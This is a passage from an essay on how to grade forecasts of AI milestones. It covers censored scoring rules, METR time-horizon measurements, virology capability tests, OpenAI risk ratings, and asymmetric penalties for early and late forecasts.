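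The method doesn't work well for a quantity with hardly any trend. The median forecaster expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The result was about 0.6%, compared with about 0.4% the year before. At that rate the forecast would come true six to eight years late, depending on which months the grader averages to get the starting value. That estimate is too precise for a survey answer that barely moved. Lifland and colleagues had a similar problem in their August grade of *AI 2027*, where public attention to AI was the biggest error, and they wondered whether they had chosen the right measure.

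The survey also included questions about OpenAI's risk levels, which need a different kind of grading. Across the whole survey, people who expected AI to surpass human workers by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. A year of results on these measures was not enough to tell which group had the more accurate view of the longer term.

### Dates forecast by AI models

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked AI models instead of people to forecast dates. They collected 4,760 scientific advances that became public between January 2024 and March 2026, and wrote 2,755 questions about the month in which an advance would appear. For each of six models, the main results cover only advances that came after its training data ended.

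Near misses earn credit on a smooth curve. If the forecast is Δ months from the true date in either direction, the score is

e^(−0.1·|Δ|).

An exact match scores 1, an error of three months scores 0.74, and an error of a year scores 0.30. In the eight-quarter example, Near scores 0.74 and Far scores 0.30. The paper also reports the average signed error and how many forecasts came within 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. Together, these figures are more informative than any single number because they show both the typical size of the errors and their direction.

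| Model | Training data ends | Median error | Within 12 months | Date score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 6.5 months late | 36% | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 13 months late | 36% | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 10 months late | 58% | 0.33 |
| GPT-OSS | June 2024 | 12 months late | 51% | 0.34 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | December 2023 | 4 months late | 75% | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 26 months late | 26% | 0.18 |

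All six models tended to date advances too late. In one case, GPT-5.4 had to predict when researchers would find a certain way to strengthen opioid painkillers in mice without worsening their side effects. Its forecast of November 2029 was 47 months later than the actual result, which came out in December 2025, and would score less than 0.01.

Wu and colleagues treat the lateness as a systematic flaw in the models, but the choice of questions must account for some of it. Every advance in the set had happened by March 2026. If a model predicted that ten advances would happen in 2026 and five of them came sooner, it would look late, because the test would leave out any that took until 2030. The possible errors are especially lopsided for GPT-5.4, whose training data ends in August 2025. If it forecasts a later month, it can be at most six months too early but years too late.

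The time limits also make the scores hard to interpret. LLaMA 3.3 has the best date score by a wide margin, although it was among the weakest models on the paper's other tasks. Its answers averaged July 2025, not far from the true average of February 2025. If the advances were spread evenly over the 27 months, a program that answered "February 2025" to every question would score about 0.55 and come within a year 93% of the time. LLaMA 3.3 did worse on both measures. The comparison is a little unfair because the program's author would have to know the period in advance, but a score of 0.50 is still no evidence of skill at dating particular discoveries.

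Comparisons between the models have the same weakness. GPT-5.4 was tested only on advances from the last seven months of the 27-month period, while LLaMA 3.3 was tested on advances from the whole period. A fairer test would ask every model about the same advances, all later than the newest model's training data, and would include proposed advances that hadn't happened by the time of grading.

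## How can a date forecast be scored when the date is unknown?

A fair test has to include milestones that haven't happened yet, so the grader needs a way to score forecasts of them. Some may never happen, and people may disagree about whether or when others did.

The simplest case is a right-censored date, where we know only that the event had not happened up to a certain time (Yanagisawa 2023, *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*). Medical statisticians face this problem because many patients are still alive when a study ends. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with such data, has versions of the log score, the CRPS and squared error that work with censored dates.

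### Scoring a milestone before it arrives

Suppose three forecasters gave these cumulative probabilities for a milestone in December 2024, and it has not arrived by December 2026.

| Chance of arrival by December of | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (median 2026) | 20% | 55% | 75% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
| Middle (median 2028) | 5% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 75% |
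| Late (median after 2030) | 1% | 3% | 6% | 10% | 15% | 20% |

Nobody can say yet whether 2028 was a good median, but the grader can already score the probabilities for 2025 and 2026. The censored log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the milestone arriving after the grading date, c. If F(c) is the forecast probability of arrival by c, the score is ln(1 − F(c)). Middle gave an 80% chance of no arrival by December 2026, so its score is ln 0.80, or −0.22. Once the milestone arrives, the grader uses the ordinary log score instead.

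The grader can cut the CRPS off at the grading date. With yearly deadlines, the grader adds up the squared errors for only the deadlines that have passed. Middle's score is 0.05² + 0.20², or about 0.04. The last two columns of the next table show what would happen if the milestone arrived in the year to December 2028 and the grader returned in December 2030.

| Forecast | Log score now | CRPS now | Log score in 2030 | CRPS in 2030 |
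|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | −0.80 | 0.34 | −2.30 | 0.94 |
| Middle | −0.22 | 0.04 | −1.61 | 0.52 |
| Late | −0.03 | 0.00 | −3.22 | 2.18 |

Late is ahead now but would be last in 2030. Until a milestone arrives, the latest forecast always leads, and a forecast of "never" has a perfect score. An interim score for one milestone is therefore weak evidence of skill. It is still part of the final score, because later events add to it without changing it. Middle's final log score of −1.61 is its current −0.22 plus −1.39 for the 25% chance it gave to 2028 if the milestone had not arrived by December 2026.

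Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, show that both scores are proper if the grader fixes the cut-off date in advance. They cut off the forecast at the same date as the observation, then apply an ordinary proper score. Only the part of the forecast before the cut-off counts, so two forecasters who agree about 2025 and 2026 get the same score now, even if one's median is 2028 and the other's is 2060.

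Quantiles work the same way. Medians of 2028 and 2100 both have no penalty so far. Middle's 10% quantile was around April 2026, eight months ago, so it has a penalty of 0.1 × 8, or 0.8 months.

The grading date should fall at the end of a forecast period. If it falls mid-year, a forecast with only yearly totals doesn't show how much of that year's probability lies before the grading date. Yanagisawa's versions of the scores handle this case with a weight that depends on the unknown true probabilities, and they are proper only if the weight is correct.

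A small change to the CRPS formula makes it improper. *Countdown Regression* (2018) introduced a version called Survival-CRPS and described it as proper, but *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) gives a counterexample. If the milestone arrives before the grading date, Survival-CRPS also penalises the forecast for probability placed on dates after the grading date. If the milestone doesn't arrive, there is no penalty for those later dates. Giving probability to distant years can therefore only worsen a forecaster's score. Middle's best report would keep 20% for the first two years and move the other 80% to 2027.

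Survival researchers traditionally scored forecasts only on the order of events, according to *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022). For AI, that would mean counting the pairs of milestones that a forecaster put in the right order. A milestone that hasn't happened yet can be paired with one that has, since the one that has happened came first. But a forecaster whose dates were all ten years too late could still get a perfect score.

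### Why resolved milestones favour early forecasts

Grading only the milestones that have resolved can give a misleading score. Suppose each milestone has a 20% chance of arriving in each of its first three years, so the right forecast for "within three years" is 60%. The grader has followed 100 milestones for four years and another 100 for exactly two.

Among the older milestones, 60 arrived within three years and 40 did not. Among the newer ones, 40 have arrived and 60 are undecided. If the grader drops the undecided ones, 100 of the remaining 140 arrived in time, or 71%. A forecaster who said 71% for every milestone would then score better than one who correctly said 60%. If the grader also dropped the 40 known failures, the best forecast would be 100%. The same fault made AI models look late in Wu and colleagues' test, where every advance had already happened.

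The censoring-weighted Brier score corrects the proportions. Let G(t) be the share of milestones that the grader follows for longer than t. For a deadline τ, a milestone that is still outstanding after τ counts fully. One that arrived at time y before the deadline has a weight of

G(τ) / G(y),

and one that the grader stopped following before the deadline has no weight. (If following stops exactly at y, G(y) includes those milestones.) In the example, half the milestones have been followed for more than three years, so arrivals in the first two years have a weight of one half and arrivals in the third year have a weight of 1. The weighted arrivals come to 60 and the failures to 40, so 60% is again the best forecast.

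The correction assumes that how long the grader follows a milestone is unrelated to when it will arrive. If question writers deliberately chose harder milestones for the newer questions, the older questions are a poor guide to what will happen in the missing third year. A grader who knows which questions are harder can calculate separate weights for them. *Survival Regression* warns that the weighted score may not be proper if such differences affect the censoring, though it attributes the problem to estimating the weights.

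The weights must also be the same for every forecaster. Some methods estimate them from the forecast being evaluated, and Jonkers and colleagues found in their experiments that this could rank a wrong forecast above the true one.

Ordinary squared error is enough when the deadline has already passed for every milestone. For example, we know whether each of the 200 milestones happened within two years.

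### Questions that resolve early

Forecasting sites have a related problem because people can change their probabilities while a question is open. Metaculus averages each forecaster's score over the life of the question. If the event happens early, the site includes a score of 0 in the average for every moment between the resolution and the scheduled closing date.

Without the zeros for the time after an early Yes, forecasters would get the best expected score by starting too high. Suppose a two-year question asks whether a company will announce a milestone, and the company makes announcements only at the end of each year. There is a 30% chance of the announcement after one year and a 20% chance after two, so the honest opening forecast is 50%. If the average covered only the time the question was open, the first year's forecast would have full weight after an early Yes but half the weight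 otherwise. Its expected weight would be 0.40 for Yes (0.30 + 0.20/2) and 0.25 for No (0.50/2), so the best opening forecast under the log score would be 0.40/0.65, or 62%. With the zeros, the first year's forecast always has half the weight, so the best opening forecast is 50%.

Metaculus makes the same argument about a question on whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. The question can resolve Yes early but No only at the end, so without the rule a forecaster could start near 100% and lower the forecast later. The rule also reduces the score for a correct forecast when the event happens early, which surprises people. A steady forecast of 80% earns +68 at each moment if the answer is Yes, but the final score is only about +7 if the event happens after a tenth of the scheduled time.

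### Adding a chance of never

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, strong forecasters and the public. In its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, respondents estimated the probability that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The median expert said 80%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Assuming such agreement occurs, the experts' median forecast for its year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

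The grader gets a single forecast by multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80%. This gives a 20% chance of agreement by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% before 2100. The remaining 20% is assigned to "not before 2100". The chance by 2050 is only 40%, so the overall median is later, at about 2057 if the probability rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065. This curve is only a rough picture of the panel's views, because the 80% and the dates are medians of separate answers, and no single expert necessarily holds both.

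With the combined curve, the forecast can be scored much sooner. On its own, the 80% can't be marked wrong until 2100, and the conditional dates can't be scored until the panel agrees. But the 20% for 2039 has a squared error of 0.04 if the panel hasn't agreed by then and 0.64 if it has. Scoring only the conditional date would also give the same score to two forecasters who both said "2035, if at all", even if one gave AGI a 95% chance and the other 5%.

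A CRPS that stops at 2100 treats "never" the same as "in 2101". If the difference between late and never matters to the user, the grader can add a squared-error term for whether the event happens before 2100. The log score is the sum of a score for whether the event happens and a score for when. If agreement comes between 2040 and 2050, the panel's curve scores ln 0.80 for whether it happens and ln 0.25 for when, or −1.61 in total.

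### A date set by opinion

For this question, AGI means a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. No test can settle that directly, so the panel judges whether a system meets the definition. A footnote in the Institute's summary defines the date differently, as the first year a commercial system beats *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, and the two dates could be years apart.

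An earlier LEAP question drew sharper criticism. It described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would later choose each as the best match. The Institute at first reported the answers as probabilities, such as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics objected that an expected share of votes is not a probability, just as a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not give the candidate a 55% chance of winning. Someone who was 51% sure that 30% of the panel would choose a scenario would answer "30%", and so would someone who was 99% sure. The Institute later changed its wording.

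The AGI question avoids that mistake by having forecasters give the probability of a majority. But a vote still measures when people come to agree, which may be years after the system exists, and the panelists who judge the outcome may have forecasts of their own at stake. They can also read the same words differently. Critics thought the "slow" scenario was close to AGI, while some people thought AI had already reached it. A vote does give forecasters a definite outcome to predict, which the question otherwise lacks. The grader should call the result the date of agreement and not score it as the date of AGI.

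### When the test runs out

Scoring a forecast against a measured milestone seems safer than scoring it against a vote. LEAP also asked for forecasts of METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task AI can complete. When the survey opened, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Assuming steady exponential growth, the experts' median forecast implied that value in early December, so it came almost seven months early.

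The chart soon could no longer measure the newest models reliably. On the day it added Mythos Preview, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". The chart still ended with Mythos in May, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). In June, METR (2026) tested the newer Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that they "are getting harder to measure".

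The experts were more likely too pessimistic than too optimistic, because Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview on the hard tasks. A grader who took the May figure as the result for 2026 would instead conclude that they had been slightly too optimistic. It is safer to conclude only that the horizon reached at least 3.1 hours, and to score the probability each expert gave to that.

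This scoring ignores most of the detail in high forecasts. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts predicting in January that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. If the grader can establish only that the final value is above 16 hours, Cotra's forecast is scored on the roughly 77% probability it implies for that range. A forecast of 1,000 hours would score slightly better, no matter how far off it was.

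The ceiling also violates the assumption behind the weighted Brier score. A test runs out because models have become good at it, so a missing measurement suggests that the next threshold is close or has passed. The median forecast for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030 among LEAP's experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. METR estimates that horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. If that trend continued after May, a model would have reached eight hours in early November 2026. Treating the missing measurement as "not yet" would then favour the forecasts with the latest dates.

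### How a new test moves an old date

METR's January 2026 revision shows that the date assigned to a milestone can change after the milestone has been reached. METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14, and retested 14 models. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of OpenAI's o3 rose from 94 to 121 minutes.

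On the old suite, the first model to pass two hours was GPT-5, which METR added to its chart in August 2025. On the new suite, it was o3, added in April. A forecast of the third quarter of 2025 was therefore right under the old suite and a quarter late under the new one, although neither model had changed. The date for passing five minutes moved later, because the first GPT-4 scored 5.4 minutes on the old suite but only 3.5 on the new one.

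Because low values fell and high ones rose, no single conversion factor links the two versions. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven systems and estimated that a doubling on the old scale corresponds to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. The sample is small, and the data are compatible with any factor from just over 2 to 2.6. Costa concludes that a dated forecast is a claim about a particular version of a measuring system.

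The human times behind the scale are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of them are an expert's value instead of a valid measurement, and that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) finds that the doubling time barely depends on how the human times are estimated, but that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With a doubling time of 131 days, that would make the date of any threshold about five months earlier or later. Counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, which would make the dates seven to ten weeks earlier.

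Using a different kind of test can matter far more. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on real work inside AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. At METR's pace, horizons take about 22 months to grow 33-fold, and Naam argues that the gap is growing. METR says that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work, so a forecast of performance on those tasks is a poor forecast of performance on real work.

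The best protection is to name the test, its version and the relevant date (a model's release, or the publication of its result) before forecasts come in, and to say what happens if the test is withdrawn. If two tests seem equally good, the grader can announce that each will count for half the score. Suppose a forecaster gave the two-hour horizon a 30% chance of being reached in the second quarter of 2025 and a 20% chance in the third. The log score is −1.20 with the new suite's date (second quarter) and −1.61 with the old suite's (third quarter), which average −1.41. Alternatively, the grader can accept either quarter and score the combined 50%, which gives −0.69. That is proper if the grader chose six-month blocks in advance, but drawing the block around the disputed dates afterwards could reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe.

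## How should forecasts of dangerous-capability tests be graded?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help a novice make a virus or break into well-protected computers. If a capability arrives sooner than forecast, safeguards may not be ready, whereas if it arrives later, somebody has paid for safeguards before they were needed. Forecasters have recently made large errors in both directions.

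### A virology test passed years ahead of forecast

The Virology Capabilities Test measures the ability to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. Between December 2024 and February 2025, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters predicted when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the test. Most expected this to happen after 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. In April 2025, the Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the best team.

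The median forecast was at least 68 months late, counting from the end of April 2025 to the end of 2030. It would get no credit even with a five-year tolerance window. The pace multiplier is less informative here because the forecasters answered only two to five months before the result. Progress was 15 to 35 times as fast as a forecast of December 2030 implied, depending on the day they answered.

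A yes/no question would have hidden most of the error. Someone who gave AI a 45% chance of passing by the end of 2030 would have a squared error of 0.30, whether it passed in April 2025 or in December 2030.

April 2025 is also only the date of the check. AI had reached the top team's level by then, perhaps earlier, so the date is left-censored. The log score is therefore the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to AI reaching that level by April 2025, which can't be determined from the published medians.

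The survey covered thirteen possible AI capabilities, and most experts expected them between 2030 and 2040. By the time the Institute published, AI had reached the virology threshold and probably one other, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. These two forecasts can already be graded because the capabilities arrived early, so they probably exaggerate how much too late the predicted dates were across the whole list.

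### A laboratory trial with less effect than forecast

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps people do the laboratory work itself. They randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models of summer 2025. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that model virus production. The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

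Thirty superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the results before they were in. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports their median predictions. The last column is the success rate with language models divided by the rate without them.

| | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
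| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.00 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The forecast of 27% was 22 percentage points too high, since only 4 of the 77 participants with language models succeeded. If each had had a 27% chance, the probability of four or fewer successes would be about one in a million, so bad luck can't explain the gap.

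The trial is much weaker evidence against the forecast ratio, because its 95% interval for the ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, includes the forecast value of 2.25. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success, and the forecasts implied slightly less than a tripling.

Which group did best also depends on the measure. Superforecasters came closest to both success rates, but virologists came closest to the ratio. Hong and colleagues later pooled the evidence from all the tasks and estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, almost exactly what the virologists' medians imply. The virologists greatly overrated novices but may have judged the effect of AI well. The evidence for this is weak because there were only 17 virologists, the interval around the 1.32 estimate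 runs from 0.69 to 2.35, and a ratio of two medians need not match any individual's belief. When Parry and colleagues ranked individuals by their S-scores on 12 questions, the top 15 included no virologists.

### Wrong size, wrong date or wrong task?

Part of the error was clearly in size. The internet-only group had no AI, so misjudging AI can't explain why the forecast for that group was nearly double the result. The forecast for the group with AI was 5.2 times the result. This splits into a factor of 1.82 for overrating novices in general and 2.85 for overrating how much AI would help them.

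Some evidence suggests that the forecast had the wrong date. Participants with language models did better at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In cell culture, 68.8% of participants with the models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they finished about six days sooner. Counting only complete success within eight weeks leaves out such progress. The predicted effect might have appeared with more time or better models.

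But nobody knows when the success rate will reach 27%. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% if the trial were repeated with new models in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those figures would make the original forecast more than five years early, though they are a poor basis for grading it because they are the same people's revised opinions.

The third possibility is that the forecasters expected the right effect on the wrong task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on biology problems that could be solved at a computer, using language models from about the same period as those in the laboratory study. Novices with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. But in the laboratory study, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and models often gave the wrong DNA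 sequences and reagents. The difference between the tasks may explain the forecasters' mistake, but it shouldn't earn them credit. They were asked about laboratory work, and anyone planning safeguards needs to know whether novices can do that work.

The difference between the tasks also helps explain why the virology forecasts were too late and the trial forecasts too high. The virology test needs only written answers, and forecasters had already underestimated AI on written tests in the 2022 tournament. In the trial, a novice had to ask the right question, notice a bad answer and carry out the procedure by hand. Hong and colleagues add that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science experiments. The trial survey also came months after o3's virology result, so some respondents may have given that result too much weight.

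A grader should therefore report the two errors separately, because they would partly cancel in an average and make the forecasters look better than they were. A general lesson such as "expect everything sooner" would have improved the virology forecasts but made the trial forecasts worse.

### Four questions about OpenAI's risk levels

The AI Digest survey asked about benchmark scores and revenue, and also whether OpenAI would report higher risk levels by the end of 2025. Under its 2023 safety framework, OpenAI rated its models low, medium, high or critical in four areas. The starting levels, median forecasts and results come from Epoch AI. The last column shows OpenAI's highest ratings for its GPT-6.2 models, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

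| Area | Level in late 2024 | Forecast for 2025 | Result | Level in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | 60% for medium or higher | Yes | Critical |
| Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear | Medium | 30% for high or higher | Yes | High (biological and chemical only) |
| Autonomy | Low | 65% for medium or higher | Yes | High (now "AI self-improvement") |
| Persuasion | Medium | 40% for high or higher | Category removed | Not tracked |

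The median forecasts had an average squared error of 0.258 on the three resolved questions, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question. Almost two thirds of the total error comes from the biology question, and its ruling was debatable. OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025, and the next month Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) announced in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that the question would resolve as ambiguous. In July, OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it had decided to treat that product as high in biology and chemistry, but under the new framework. Epoch AI judges that a later model, GPT-5.2, seems to have met the old definition too.

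If the grader drops the biology question, the average error falls to 0.141, which is much better than answering 50%. If the answer had been "no", the average error would have been 0.124. Metaculus ran the same question and at one point showed a 10% chance. A forecaster who gave that probability would get a squared error of 0.81 if the ruling was "yes" and 0.01 if it was "no". The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that the person who made the survey's rulings also chose its scoring method, and stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason.

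The grader should leave out the persuasion question because it has no answer. Counting it as "no" would give the forecasters a squared error of 0.16 because OpenAI changed its paperwork.

Yes/no scoring also ignores how soon and how far the levels rose. OpenAI's models had reached medium in both cybersecurity and autonomy by April 2025, but the forecasts would have scored the same if that had happened on 31 December. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model with a critical rating for cybersecurity. Two participants who had both given a 60% chance of "medium or higher" would get the same score, even if one expected "critical" by 2026 and the other not before 2040. Asking for the probability of every level at the end of each of several years would reveal this difference, and the grader could then use an ordinal score.

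Levels are still a coarse measure. The biological and chemical rating was high in both July 2025 and November 2026, but this gives little information about how much changed in between. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models on its biology tests and no distinct step change. To score forecasts of progress within a level, a grader needs results like these as well as the ratings.

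### A price for each month

OpenAI's first critical rating shows how an early warning can delay work. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company said it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model, paused work and slowed the model down. Less than a month later, it concluded that Astra had reached the critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards. If the alarm had been false, OpenAI would have lost that time for nothing, and its staff and customers might have taken the next alarm less seriously. A late warning can leave too little time to prepare. For example, a law requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA can take years to pass and enforce, and the danger may arrive first.

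As with the S-score, unequal costs move the best single date away from the median, and a simple rule shows how far. Let a be the price of each month that a forecast is too early, and b the price of each month that it is too late. Let F(q) be the probability that the capability arrives by date q. If a forecaster who has named q moves the date one month later, this saves a if the capability arrives after q, and adds b if it arrives before. The best date is where the two balance:

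a(1 − F(q)) = b·F(q), so F(q) = a/(a + b).

If a scoring rule penalizes each month that a forecast is too late three times as much as each month it is too early, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by naming the date by which they think there is a 25% chance that the capability will have arrived.

The virology survey published only summaries of its dates, so this example uses an invented forecaster whose median is the end of 2030. The forecaster assigns 10% to the end of 2026, 20% to the end of 2028, 25% to the end of 2030, 25% to the end of 2034 and 20% to the end of 2040. The last column uses the actual result, from the end of April 2025.

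| Date named (end of year) | Expected penalty, equal prices | Expected penalty, late months triple | Actual penalty, late months triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 60 |
| 2028 | 55.2 | 60.0 | 132 |
| 2030 | 45.6 | 64.8 | 204 |
| 2034 | 50.4 | 122.4 | 348 |

Tripling the weight on lateness moves the best date to forecast from 2030 to 2028. That would have reduced the actual penalty by about a third, but the forecast would still have been 44 months late. No choice of weights could have produced a forecast of 2025, because this forecaster gave that year zero probability.

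The rule assumes that every extra month of lateness does more harm. If testers notice the capability at once and safeguards take two years to build, nobody goes unprotected for more than two years, however late the forecast was. With lateness capped at 24 months, the expected penalties become 60.0 for 2028, 57.6 for 2030 and 54.0 for 2034, so the best date is later than the median. With a cap of 36 months, 2028 is best again. The case for forecasting early therefore depends on safeguards being slow to build or tests being slow to reveal the danger.

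The survey's risk estimates can be used to set the prices. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert would put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 1.25%. Safeguards against misuse of the models, together with mandatory screening of DNA orders, would lower this to 0.4%. Delaying these measures therefore adds 0.85 percentage points of annual risk, or at least 71 expected deaths for each month of delay. If a grader values each life at $10 million, a late month costs about $710 million. The three-to-one ratio then applies if safeguards cost about $240 million a month. If they cost $80 million, the ratio is about nine to one, and the best date to forecast is the one by which AI has a 10% chance of having reached the capability.

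These prices may be too high for the virology test, because a model that passes a written test may not enable novices to make viruses. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a new trial in which 25% of people succeeded with language models and 5% without. Their median estimate of the annual risk of a major outbreak rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%. If safeguards removed the whole increase, each month of delay in adding them would cost about $330 million. With safeguards costing $240 million a month, the best date to forecast would be the one by which there is a 42% chance that the test has been passed, which is close to the median.

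The same reasoning applies to the yes/no question about biology. If failing to prepare is three times as bad as preparing unnecessarily, preparing is worthwhile whenever the probability is above 25%. The survey's 30% forecast was on the wrong side of 50%, but a planner using it with that 25% threshold would have prepared in time.

### Should the score include the costs?

The argument for penalising a predicted date more heavily when it is too late than when it is too early is strongest if the forecaster gives only one date. Planners may treat that date as a deadline, and if it is an honest and well-calibrated median, the capability will arrive before it half the time. A symmetric score encourages forecasters to give that median, even if everyone who relies on it would much prefer a forecast that errs on the early side.

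The opposing view is that forecasters should say what they expect and let whoever makes the decision weigh the consequences of errors. A health ministry, an AI company and a firm that sells synthetic DNA would weigh them differently, so no single weighting suits them all. Weighting can also damage trust. With a three-to-one ratio, a well-calibrated forecaster names dates that pass without the event three times out of four, and people who take those dates for best guesses will see a series of false alarms. A score lenient towards overstated danger would also have discounted much of the error in the trial forecasts, even though the forecast of 27% was far from the actual 5.2%.

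The second view is more convincing when forecasters can give several dates or a full distribution, because each user can then pick the date that fits how they weigh early and late errors. If forecasters can give only one date, the grader should ask explicitly for "the date by which you see a one-in-four chance" and score the answers with the S-score at the 25% level. Apart from scale, this is the same penalty as the three-to-one rule, but readers can see that the answer isn't a best guess.

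Graders can also give early warnings extra weight without asking forecasters to report earlier dates than they believe. They can collect the dates by which forecasters see a 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% chance of the event, and double the weight of the S-scores for the first two. Honest answers still get the best expected score at every level. In the virology survey, a forecaster with a median of 2031 and a 10% date of June 2025 would have scored badly at the 50% level but been only two months late at the 10% level. A planner who used the 10% date would have been nearly ready.

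## Can credit for near misses be gamed?

A forecaster whose 10% date is only two months late deserves some credit for being close. But any rule that gives credit for closeness also gives some to people who know nothing, and they can get more by naming many dates, repeatedly moving a single date, or wording a claim so loosely that every outcome seems near it. A grader who picks the tolerance after the event can also give them too much credit.

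### Naming many dates

Suppose the grader in the eight-quarter example accepts any forecast within one quarter of the milestone. A forecaster can then guarantee a hit by naming quarters 2, 5 and 8, because every quarter is either on that list or next to one that is. Naming all three also raises the expected Fractions Skill Score (FSS). For a forecaster who thinks all eight quarters are equally likely, it gives an expected FSS of 0.51 with a three-quarter window, compared with 0.38 for the best single date.

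The Aegis benchmark has the same weakness. In it, an AI judge reads a conversation between AI agents and names the ones at fault. Xu and Gao (2026) found in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that blaming every agent scores 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit for partly correct lists, close to GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only a perfect list counts, blaming every agent scores 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scores 20.7%.

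One defence is one-to-one matching, which adds the fixed penalty u for each leftover prediction. If u is two quarters and the milestone arrives in quarter 5, the three-date forecast gets a penalty of 4 for its two spare dates, compared with 1 for Near and 2 for None.

For a single milestone, this defence works for any value of *u*. Suppose a forecaster names two dates, and the closer one is *a* quarters off. The penalty is *u* plus the smaller of *a* and 2*u*. Naming only the closer date would incur a penalty of the smaller of *a* and 2*u*, and naming only the other would incur at most 2*u*. The average of these two penalties is never more than the penalty for naming both dates, so at least one of the dates has an expected penalty alone that is no higher than the expected penalty for naming both.

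The drawback is that an honest forecaster who expects a launch at either the spring or the autumn conference has to leave one out. Asking for probabilities avoids this, because the forecaster can include both dates as long as the probabilities add up to 100%. A forecast of one third on each of quarters 2, 5 and 8 gets a total squared error of 1.89 over the overlapping three-quarter windows. That is barely better than Near's 2, and worse than the 1.72 from putting one eighth on every quarter.

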